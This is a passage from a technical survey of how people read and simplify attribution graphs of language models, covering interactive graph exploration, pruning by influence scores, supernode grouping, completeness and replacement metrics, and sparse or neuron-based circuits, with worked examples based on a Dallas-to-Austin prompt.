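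Their 2005 follow-up, *Supporting visual queries on medium sized node-link diagrams*, used networks of 32, 100, 320, 1,000 and 3,200 nodes. When a participant selected a node with the mouse, the computer used a breadth-first search to find its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. It then highlighted that part of the network with motion, a static cue or both. A fourth condition had no highlighting.

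People could quickly answer questions about nodes a few hops apart with highlighting, even in the largest network, but made many errors without it in a network of only 32 nodes. Moving and static highlights worked equally well this time, so a designer has little reason to prefer motion for highlighting a single neighbourhood.

Motion is more useful for comparing two neighbourhoods. In a second experiment, people judged whether two highlighted parts of a network shared any nodes. They did this quickly and with few errors when one part moved and the other had a static highlight. In the Dallas graph, everything that "Dallas" affects could move while everything that "capital" affects turned orange. "Say Austin" would move and turn orange, because both affect it.

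Highlighting a node's neighbours works only if they make up a small part of the graph. In a graph with two edges per node, an average node has four neighbours. In the typical pruned image graph of Mazur and colleagues, an average node has about 53 direct causes and 53 direct effects, so selecting one node would highlight a third of the graph. Highlighting can also fail at much lower densities. Yoghourdjian and colleagues describe an experiment by Okoe and colleagues with 900 nodes and 2,500 edges, in which more than half the answers were wrong. Okoe and colleagues thought the large number of edges had cancelled out the benefit of highlighting.

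### Expanding from a chosen node

Software can also start with one node and add others only when the reader asks for them. Van Ham and Perer (2009), in *Search, Show Context, Expand on Demand*, applied this to a graph of US court cases with over 300,000 nodes and 3.3 million edges, where each edge is a citation from one case to another. The reader searches for a case, sees a small graph around it, and can click on any node to see more of its surroundings.

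The program has to decide which nodes to show first, because some cases have hundreds of neighbours. It gives each node a score:

interest = general importance + match with the search + closeness to the chosen node.

It then adds the neighbour with the highest score, considers that node's neighbours as well, and repeats this until the graph reaches a set size. This procedure can miss an important node if the nodes leading to it have low scores. Van Ham and Perer therefore let each node inherit a fraction of the importance of its most important neighbour.

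Suppose the fraction is a half, each hop from the chosen case subtracts one point, and the search terms make no difference. The program has room for two more cases.

| Case | Importance | Hops away | Score without inheritance | Score with inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Another case, reached through the ordinary one | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Obscure case | 0 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
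| Landmark case, reached through the obscure one | 10 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

Without inheritance, the program adds the first two cases and never reaches the landmark, but with inheritance it adds the obscure case and then the landmark.

Van Ham and Perer demonstrated the method by using it themselves to explore the citations. Their demonstration shows that the method can produce a manageable picture from an enormous graph, but it doesn't measure how often readers draw the right conclusions. The picture also depends on the scores. If general importance is measured by number of edges, as it can be in this method, a case with few citations may stay hidden even if it answers the reader's question.

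### Moving along links

On a large drawing, the next node on a path may be off the screen. Readers usually reach it by zooming out, moving across and zooming in again. *Topology-Aware Navigation in Large Networks* (Moscovich, Chevalier and colleagues, 2009) presents two methods that use the connections instead. With Link Sliding, the reader drags along an edge and the view follows. With Bring & Go, pointing at a node pulls all its neighbours close to it, and the reader can choose one and travel to its place in the drawing.

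Moscovich and colleagues compared these with two improved versions of traditional navigation. Participants had to explore a node's neighbours and return to nodes they had already visited. Bring & Go was significantly faster than the other methods. Users don't have to follow each line to its end, which is the slow part of finding neighbours in a crowded drawing.

The two graphs in this experiment had 1,000 nodes each, one with 1,485 edges and the other with 2,488. People took significantly longer and made significantly more errors with the denser graph, although its nodes averaged only about five neighbours, compared with three in the other. Pulling a hundred neighbours of a circuit node into one place would create new clutter and temporarily move features out of the columns that show which word of the prompt they belong to.

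### Collapsing groups into summaries

A summary replaces many nodes with a few shapes. Yoghourdjian's thesis, *All Diagrams Neat and Beautiful, All Networks Great and Small* (2018), presents Graph Thumbnails, which show how tightly connected the parts of a network are. Repeatedly removing every node with fewer than *k* neighbours, until all the remaining nodes have at least *k*, leaves the *k*-core. Raising *k* gives smaller and smaller cores, which the thumbnail draws as nested circles.

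One example in the thesis reduces a network of 3,273 proteins and 15,631 interactions to a single small picture. Yoghourdjian ran two user studies, one on judging how similar networks are and one on understanding their structure, and concluded that people could do such overview tasks efficiently even for very large networks. *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) recommends thumbnails for comparing many graphs, but notes that they lose individual nodes and local structure.

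The simplified Dallas diagram, which has six boxes, shows this loss. All six are in the 1-core. "Capital" and the output "Austin" have only one neighbour each, so they drop out of the 2-core. That leaves "say a capital" with only one neighbour, so it drops out too. The thumbnail would show one circle inside another, with "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin" in the inner one. But it would have no labels, arrows or signs, and an Oakland graph with the same structure would look identical.

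Supernodes are more useful for explaining a circuit because they keep labels and arrows. But collapsing nodes can slow readers down. In one experiment in the 2018 survey, people always took longer to find a label inside a collapsed group than one outside it.

### Stereo and motion

The strongest evidence that people can trace paths in a large visible graph comes from three-dimensional displays. Ware and Franck (1996), in *Evaluating Stereo and Motion Cues for Visualizing Information Nets in Three Dimensions*, found that motion helped people more than stereo viewing, in which each eye sees a slightly different image. Ware and Mitchell (2008), in *Visualizing Graphs in Three Dimensions*, combined the two on a very high-resolution display. Unskilled observers could see paths in graphs of 333 nodes with an error rate below 10%, and skilled observers could do so with up to 1,000 nodes.

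These graphs were far larger than those that most people could not read in the 2020 experiment, but the results don't contradict each other, because stereo depth and motion give the reader information that a flat static drawing lacks. Two lines that cross on a flat page can be at different depths in a stereo display, and they visibly move apart when the graph turns. Ware and Mitchell put the improvement over flat displays at about ten times, which implies that flat drawings worked only up to somewhere between 30 and 100 nodes.

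Density also mattered in three dimensions. In a second experiment, Ware and Mitchell varied nodes and edges separately and found that the number of edges minus the number of nodes best accounted for the errors. A connected graph without loops has one edge fewer than it has nodes, and each additional edge creates an alternative route between nodes. A graph with 1,000 nodes and few extra edges could therefore be easier to read than a much smaller, denser one.

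This difference explains the 2020 results for flat diagrams less well. Most answers were correct for graphs with 50 nodes and 200 edges (a difference of 150), but not for graphs with 100 nodes and 200 edges (a difference of 100). The typical pruned image graph has a difference of about 16,000, so stereo viewing alone is unlikely to be enough.

### What exploration costs

Interaction reduces how much readers have to look at, but they have to decide where to look, remember earlier views and combine them. They may also never open the part that matters.

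Several experiments have measured some of these drawbacks. In the software experiment by Cornelissen and colleagues, the group with the interactive tool did worse on a task that gave them no starting point. Another measured drawback is the longer search for labels in collapsed groups. *Dynamic Insets for Context-Aware Graph Navigation* (Ghani, Henry Riche and Elmqvist, 2011) cites earlier work showing that zooming and moving across a large network can be tedious and disorienting. It adds that Link Sliding and Bring & Go don't show what surrounds the nodes a reader could go to, which would help the reader choose between them.

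The effort of combining views is easiest to see when two paths nearly cancel. The reader can compare the paths directly if both are on the screen, but if the second appears only after the first has gone, the reader has to remember the first path's effect or write it down to notice the near-cancellation.

Missing something altogether is harder to measure, because most experiments ask questions with a known answer. The best evidence comes from LaToza and Myers's study, in which some developers introduced bugs because they had no reason to open code only a few calls away.

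### A session with an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues designed their interface for tracing important paths, returning to nodes seen earlier, and looking up what a feature means only when necessary. Neuronpedia, a website for studying the inside of language models, has a similar public interface. People had generated over 7,000 attribution graphs there by the time Lindsey and colleagues published their joint report. This is evidence that people use the interface, but it doesn't measure how well they understand the graphs.

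A reader studying the Dallas prompt could start by clicking the output "Austin" and looking at its strongest inputs, which include the "say Austin" features. The reader checks the text that activates one of these features, then pins the feature to a separate subgraph by clicking it while holding a modifier key. The inputs to "say Austin" lead to the Texas and "say a capital" features, and their inputs lead back to the words "Dallas" and "capital". The reader can then group the pinned features into supernodes and test the result by suppressing one group in the model.

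| Action | Burden it removes | Burden it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the output | Choosing among hundreds of nodes | Deciding how far back to trace |
| Inspect the strongest inputs | Following lines through crossings | Judging whether the weaker inputs matter |
| Open a feature's details | Remembering what every feature responds to | Finding the way back to the path |
| Pin a feature | Remembering which nodes seemed important | Deciding what is important before seeing the whole mechanism |
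| Build a subgraph | Ignoring hundreds of irrelevant nodes | Remembering that causes outside it still exist |

A reader exploring a graph interactively looks at one node's inputs at a time and may never have to trace a line through a tangle, so the limits on line tracing in static drawings don't apply directly. But a node in a dense graph can have dozens of inputs, and if the reader looks at only the strongest ones, the omissions add up with each step.

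Suppose a reader always opens the three strongest inputs to each node, these inputs carry 60% of the influence on that node, and every path has four hops. After four steps, the reader has opened up to 120 nodes, but the paths among them carry only 0.6⁴, or about 13%, of the total influence. If the three inputs carried 95% at each step, the paths would carry about 81%. A reader can't tell which case applies from the pinned nodes alone, so an interface should also show how much of each node's input comes from nodes the reader hasn't opened.

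Even careful exploration leaves some gaps. Lindsey and colleagues report that reconstruction error nodes, which have no inputs to explore, often prevent readers from tracing important circuits.

### The case for static pictures

Two people exploring the same graph may open different nodes and reach different conclusions without realising they have seen different evidence. With a static picture, every reader sees the same nodes and edges, so a writer can refer to "the arrow from 'Dallas' that bypasses 'Texas'", and a critic can reply that the arrow should be thinner or that a negative input is missing.

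A static picture also lets readers follow the result in a few minutes, without repeating the hours of work the researcher may have spent deciding what to open.

The drawback of a static picture is that the researcher has chosen what to show. A critic who suspects the researcher left out an important path can check this in the interactive graph but not in the picture. Ameisen and colleagues publish both forms for several prompts, and readers can point at a box in the simplified diagram to see the features in it.

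To make such a check, readers need the exact graph that the researcher used, including its pruning settings and the list of pinned nodes. A record of every node the researcher opened would also help, because it would show whether the researcher examined and rejected a missing path or never looked at it.

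## Reducing a neural circuit graph to a readable size

An attribution graph shrinks in two stages before it becomes a picture like the Dallas diagram. Software prunes the nodes and edges that influence the output least, and then a person groups some of the remaining features into supernodes. Either stage can remove something a reader needs. Some researchers have instead tried to start from a smaller circuit by choosing different nodes or training models with fewer connections.

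### How pruning works

To prune a graph, the software needs to know how much each node matters to the output, including its effects through other nodes. Ameisen and colleagues calculate this as follows:

1. Replace every edge value with its absolute value, so that −4 becomes 4.
2. Divide each edge by the sum of all the edges into the same node. Each node's inputs now add up to 1, and each edge is a share of its target's input.
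3. Put the shares in a matrix *A*, with a row for each target and a column for each source, and calculate *B* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*. Here *I* is the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.
4. Read each node's influence from the output's row of *B*. If the graph has several candidate outputs, average their rows, weighted by the probability the model gives each one.
5. Rank the nodes by influence and keep them, from the top, up to a chosen share of the total. The default is 80%.

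The formula in step 3 adds up the strengths of all the paths between two nodes. The strength of a path is the product of its shares, so *A* covers the one-hop paths, *A*² the two-hop paths, and so on. The total is *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …, which ends after a few terms because the graph has no loops. Multiplying *I* + *A* + *A*² + … by *I* − *A* leaves only *I*, since the other terms cancel. The sum including *I* is therefore (*I* − *A*)⁻¹, and subtracting *I* gives *B*.

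The software then prunes the edges between the remaining nodes. An edge's score is its share of the target's input multiplied by the target's influence on the output. By default, the software keeps the edges that make up 98% of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues call both thresholds arbitrary. They chose the values by hand to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to interpret.

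The ranking has some experimental support. On 20 prompts, the team switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output changed. A feature's influence predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and much better than its activation did.

### A four-node example

Suppose a graph has a word W, two features P and Q, and an output O. The table shows the edges into each node before and after the first two steps.

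| Target | Edge values | Shares of input |
|---|---|---|
| P | W: +4 | W: 1 |
| Q | W: +6, P: −2 | W: 0.75, P: 0.25 |
| O | P: +5, Q: −4, W: +1 | P: 0.5, Q: 0.4, W: 0.1 |

Q has only one path to the output, so its influence is 0.4. P has a direct path worth 0.5 and a path through Q worth 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, which makes 0.6. W has four paths:

| Path from W | Strength |
|---|---|
| W → O | 0.1 |
| W → P → O | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
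| W → Q → O | 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 |
| W → P → Q → O | 1 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 |
| Total | 1.0 |

The three influences add up to 2. W and P account for 1.6, exactly 80%, so the default threshold keeps them and removes Q. The output stays because the graph is meant to explain it. The second stage keeps all three remaining edges because the two strongest make up only 91% of the total edge score.

Step 1 discards the sign. If Q's edge to the output were +4 instead of −4, the output's total input would be 10 instead of 2, but every influence in the ranking would be unchanged.

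In this example, pruning removes the only node that opposes the output. A reader of the pruned graph would add the remaining inputs, +5 and +1, and get a total of 6, three times the true value. The same reader would expect suppressing P to lower the total by 5. But P also inhibits Q, so suppressing P raises Q's input from 4 to 6. If Q's negative effect on the output grows in proportion, the total falls by 7.

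Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative to step 1. This would be worse for Q, whose influence would then be zero at any threshold. With absolute values, an inhibiting feature ranks as high as an equally strong exciting one, and a higher threshold would keep Q.

The graph omits some inhibition even before pruning, because it contains only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress a group of "can't answer" features. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so the graph leaves them out at any pruning threshold, even though their inactivity is part of the reason the model answers. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

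### One prompt at four thresholds

Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt at four different thresholds.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first nodes lowers completeness very little. Going from 236 nodes to 137 lowers it by 0.04, or about 0.004 for every ten nodes removed. A reader who finds 55 nodes too many can halve the graph to 27, but this lowers completeness by 0.12, or about 0.043 for every ten nodes removed, which is roughly ten times the earlier rate.

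Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, define the completeness score as the share of the input to the displayed nodes that comes from other displayed nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. Readers can easily mistake this for the share of the model's behaviour that the graph explains. The paper also uses a stricter measure, the replacement score, which is the share of influence that passes from the words to the output entirely through displayed nodes.

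With Q pruned from the four-node graph, the displayed nodes supply all of P's input but only 60% of the output's. The output has a weight of 1, and P has a weight of 0.5 because that is its remaining influence. Completeness is (1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.73. The replacement score is lower, at 0.6, the sum of the path through P (0.5) and the direct path (0.1).

The two scores can differ much more in real graphs. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", a graph built with a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement score is probably lower with per-layer transcoders because their graphs have longer paths, and a path counts towards replacement only if every step is explained.

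Both scores ignore signs because they use the same shares as the ranking. The pruned four-node graph triples the output's apparent input despite having a completeness score of 0.73. A high score indicates that little input is missing, but not whether the missing input would raise or lower the output.

### How people form supernodes

Even 55 nodes contain a lot of repetition. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter matters here, and all three features excite the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one supernode.

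The researchers group features by judgment, without a fixed rule. They look at the text that activates each feature, the words it promotes, and its incoming and outgoing edges, and decide which of these matters for the claim they want to make. They tried clustering features automatically, but no method produced all the groups they needed. A group can include a feature with several unrelated meanings if one of them fits. For example, the "Michael Jordan" group contains a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

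With so much freedom, researchers can easily find the groups they expect. Lindsey and colleagues partly guard against this by fixing their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention.

An arrow between two supernodes is a weighted average. Ameisen and colleagues take the share of each target feature's input that comes from the source group, and give more weight to target features that get most of their input from outside their own group. Suppose that a target group has two features:

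| Target feature | Share of input from the source group | Share of input from outside its own group |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The arrow has a strength of (1.0 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 1.5, or about 0.47. A reader who sees only this number can't tell that the source matters three times as much to one feature as to the other.

### What grouping discards

Lindsey and colleagues often find the same feature active at several neighbouring positions in the prompt, usually with similar edges at each. Grouping these copies into one box loses little except their exact positions.

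Differences in group size matter more. In the acronym graph, the "say D_" box contains six features and the "say _A" box contains only one. When the researchers reversed the activity of "say _A", the output hardly changed, and they had to intervene five times as strongly to see a clear effect. The two boxes look alike in a diagram, so a reader has no reason to expect this.

Labels also make groups look more general than they are. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Each feature that promoted "during" was active on only some. A box labelled "say 'during'" could therefore appear in all twelve diagrams but contain different features in each, and a reader comparing them would think the model had used the same features every time.

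A feature can also have a narrower meaning than the label on its box. One of the features in the Texas group responds to text about law and government in Texas. The short label is reasonable on the Dallas prompt, where only the Texas part of that meaning is relevant, but on a prompt about Texas courts it would hide the relevant part about law and government.

### How many groups people make

Patel and colleagues counted the groups in 15 graphs that people had annotated for *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program for building attribution graphs. On average, the annotators put 33.7 features into 6.6 groups in each graph. Graphs pruned at the threshold used for this comparison had about 585 features, so the groups would cover around 6% of them. However, the annotators may have started from graphs of a different size.

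The annotators' average of 6.6 groups doesn't show that working memory limited them, even though it is close to Miller's seven. They were diagramming simple mechanisms, such as a two-step recall, which may not need more than six or seven boxes, and they had to fit the result on a screen. A language model in the same study made about as many groups, which suggests that the number came from the prompts or the task. GPT-5 mini formed 7.1 groups on average when given the 50 most influential features and 8.3 when given all of them. It mostly put the extra features into existing groups, which grew from about 4 features each to 26. People wrote the model's instructions, though, so its groups aren't fully independent of human preferences.

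Patel and colleagues compared the quality of the human and automated groups with two tests. In one, a language model read a description of a group and had to identify which of ten features belonged to it. In the other, it had to identify which five of ten texts activated features in the group.

| Groups | Finding the feature | Finding the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automated, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
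| Automated, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

Human groups scored much higher than random ones, so the features in a human group have something in common that a description can capture. The automated groups' advantage at finding features is harder to interpret, because the pipeline forms its groups from written descriptions of features, ignoring the edges, and the test uses the same kind of descriptions. A person may have grouped two features because they feed the same node, which the test would not reward. The groups with 26 features each also scored best, though they are not obviously the easiest for a person to understand. Language models formed the automated groups, described them and did the tests, so the scores don't measure how well a human reader understands the graph.

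The automated method costs about 60 cents for a graph of 585 features, whereas a full annotation can take a researcher one to two hours. The automated method is less useful when small differences between features matter. On arithmetic prompts, its labels were too coarse to show the structure researchers already knew was there.

### Testing groups on the model

Birardi and Paulo form supernodes by checking how each feature behaves on several related prompts. On the Dallas prompt, one feature seemed to respond to the word "is". On other prompts it was also active on "the" and "as", always just before "capital". Comparing prompts was necessary to identify it as a "say 'capital'" feature.

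They tested the groups by trying to change the model's answer. For a question about a city in another state, they suppressed that state's features, amplified the Dallas, Texas and Austin features, and checked whether Gemma-2-2B now answered "Austin". The table compares their automated groups for the Dallas prompt with a human annotation of the same prompt.

| | Human | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Features in groups | 21 | 458 |
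| Supernodes | 5 | 8 |
| Completeness score | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Replacement score | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Successful changes, out of 49 states | 38 | 40 |

The human annotation accounts for much less of the graph, but its 21 features changed the answer almost as well as the 458. Most of the graph seems unnecessary for controlling this one behaviour. The comparison covers only the Texas features, because the features to suppress came from the automated groups in both cases.

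Influence alone was a poor guide for choosing features. When Birardi and Paulo chose the most influential features regardless of meaning, they succeeded for at most 6 of the 49 states. Random features never succeeded. A pruned graph can therefore contain many influential features that have little to do with the step a reader wants to understand, so it is useful to have people select 21 of them.

The success rates are best cases, because Birardi and Paulo tried different combinations of groups and different strengths for each state. The test also measures control over the model, and a person could use the 21 features to change the answer reliably without knowing how the model gets from Dallas to Texas.

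### What published diagrams leave out

Researchers at Anthropic acknowledge that their diagrams omit a lot. Ameisen and colleagues write that their graphs are still complex and take considerable time and effort to understand, and that the mechanisms are hard to condense into a short story. They say their published examples simplify an understanding that was already limited. Lindsey and colleagues write that, even in fairly simple cases, the model's mechanisms can apparently be described faithfully only by an "overwhelmingly large causal graph".

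Ameisen and colleagues also deliberately did not measure whether the simplified diagrams are sufficient to explain the model's behaviour. The diagrams often leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting. On an addition prompt, for example, many features only represent that the text is about maths, or make a numerical answer more likely. These features are necessary, but they don't explain why the model answers 95, and a diagram that omits them would score lower on a sufficiency test.

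This is a fair reason not to rely on such a test, but without one, readers cannot tell whether an omission is important. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing related prompts and setting aside the features that are active on all of them. For addition, the features for "this is a maths problem" would drop out because they are active for every sum, while those for particular digits would remain. Researchers could then measure the sufficiency of the remaining features and how much information the diagram has lost.

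The published examples are also selected from the quarter or so of prompts that gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight, so readers who know only these diagrams will probably expect the method to work more often than it does. Lindsey and colleagues say that when it works, a trained reader can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and see the overall picture in one to two hours.

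Many of the failures would remain even if the graph were smaller. One prompt asks when the Second World War ended and gives three options, and the model correctly picks (B), 1945. Its graph links the answer to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", but doesn't show how the model worked out that 1945 was correct, because that step depends on attention. In another case, the model refused a request for malware hidden in oddly capitalised and misspelt text. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were reconstruction errors, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

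### Starting from a smaller circuit

Pruning and grouping both simplify an existing graph. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained models with very few connections. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept an ordinary model and used its own neurons as nodes. The table compares both approaches with cross-layer transcoders and gives an example circuit from each.

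| | Cross-layer transcoders | Weight-sparse models | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 55 nodes for an acronym, after default pruning | 12 nodes and 9 edges for closing a string | About 200 neurons for matching a verb to its subject |
| Extra computing | Estimated 210 hours on an H100 chip for a model with 2 billion parameters, 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion | 100 to 1,000 times as much as an ordinary model of similar ability | No extra training |
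| Human work | One to two hours per graph, when the method works | About a day per circuit | Choosing and grouping neurons by hand |

The sizes are not directly comparable because the acronym graph covers one prompt, while the other two circuits cover a whole task. The kinds of node also differ. Gao and colleagues split the model so finely that a single neuron with one input and one output counts as three nodes and two edges.

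### Models with few connections

Gao and colleagues trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. By the end, only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections can't spread a concept over many others, so the model has to use simpler circuits.

They then wrote 20 small tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it with every other node fixed at its average activity. Nobody ran this kind of sufficiency test on the simplified attribution graphs. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. When the researchers instead fixed only the circuit's nodes, performance on the task fell sharply.

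The circuit for closing a string is small enough to describe in full. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there, so the model can use the matching mark. Unlike an attribution graph, this circuit explains why the model attends to the opening mark.

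A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It gives each opening bracket a signal, averages the signal over all the text so far, and predicts two brackets if the average is high enough. Someone who understands this can predict that the model will close a very long nested list with one bracket when it needs two, because the many other symbols dilute the average. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the full model, and found that ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. They could also make the model add an extra bracket by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list.

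This is good evidence of comprehension, because the prediction was about inputs that the researchers had not used to find the circuit. But the readers had built the models themselves. They chose three circuits that looked simple, spent about a day on each, and removed some leftover nodes by hand.

The small drawings also depend on knowing the task in advance. The task uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the string circuit's four main components to the rest of the model. The simplified drawing of the bracket circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the six channels it uses have 283 edges, and the parts left out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. Someone looking for unknown behaviour in the model would have to consider all 1,500 edges.

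*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models. This could help a reader check one edge at a time. But the same weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each, so a reader who understood every edge would still have to combine them.

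Inefficiency is the main obstacle to using sparse models more widely. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to be as efficient as ordinary models, and consider it infeasible to train the most capable models this way. They also had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. As a partial solution, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between the two at each layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became more likely to use the other mark. They call this result preliminary. Even if the method improves, they expect the circuits for complex behaviour in capable models to be extremely large.

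### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers mostly gave up on neurons as nodes because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons measured the wrong part of the model. Those studies used the output of each MLP, which mixes the contributions of many neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activity before this mixing, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

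One experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and sentence openings such as "The parents", where the next verb should be "are" and not "is". Keeping about 200 neurons active and fixing the others at their averages almost fully preserved the model's preference for the right verb. Fixing only those 200 at their averages removed nearly all of it. Neurons are part of the model itself, so a circuit made of them has no reconstruction errors.

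Two hundred neurons is a small number for a model of this size, but a circuit with few neurons can still have far too many edges to read as a node-link diagram. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 most important neurons and removed the weakest edges. They had to keep about 100,000 edges to preserve just over 80% of the model's preference. That is a linear density of at least 100 edges per neuron, about twice that of the typical pruned image graph of Mazur and colleagues.

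On the Dallas question, the method found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched the groups Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's answer in ways that fitted their labels. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

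The two-step account of Dallas is more convincing because the results agree across two models and two kinds of node. But picking neurons for their meaningful descriptions also makes a neat diagram more likely, and it left out 234 of the 257 neurons (91%). Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.
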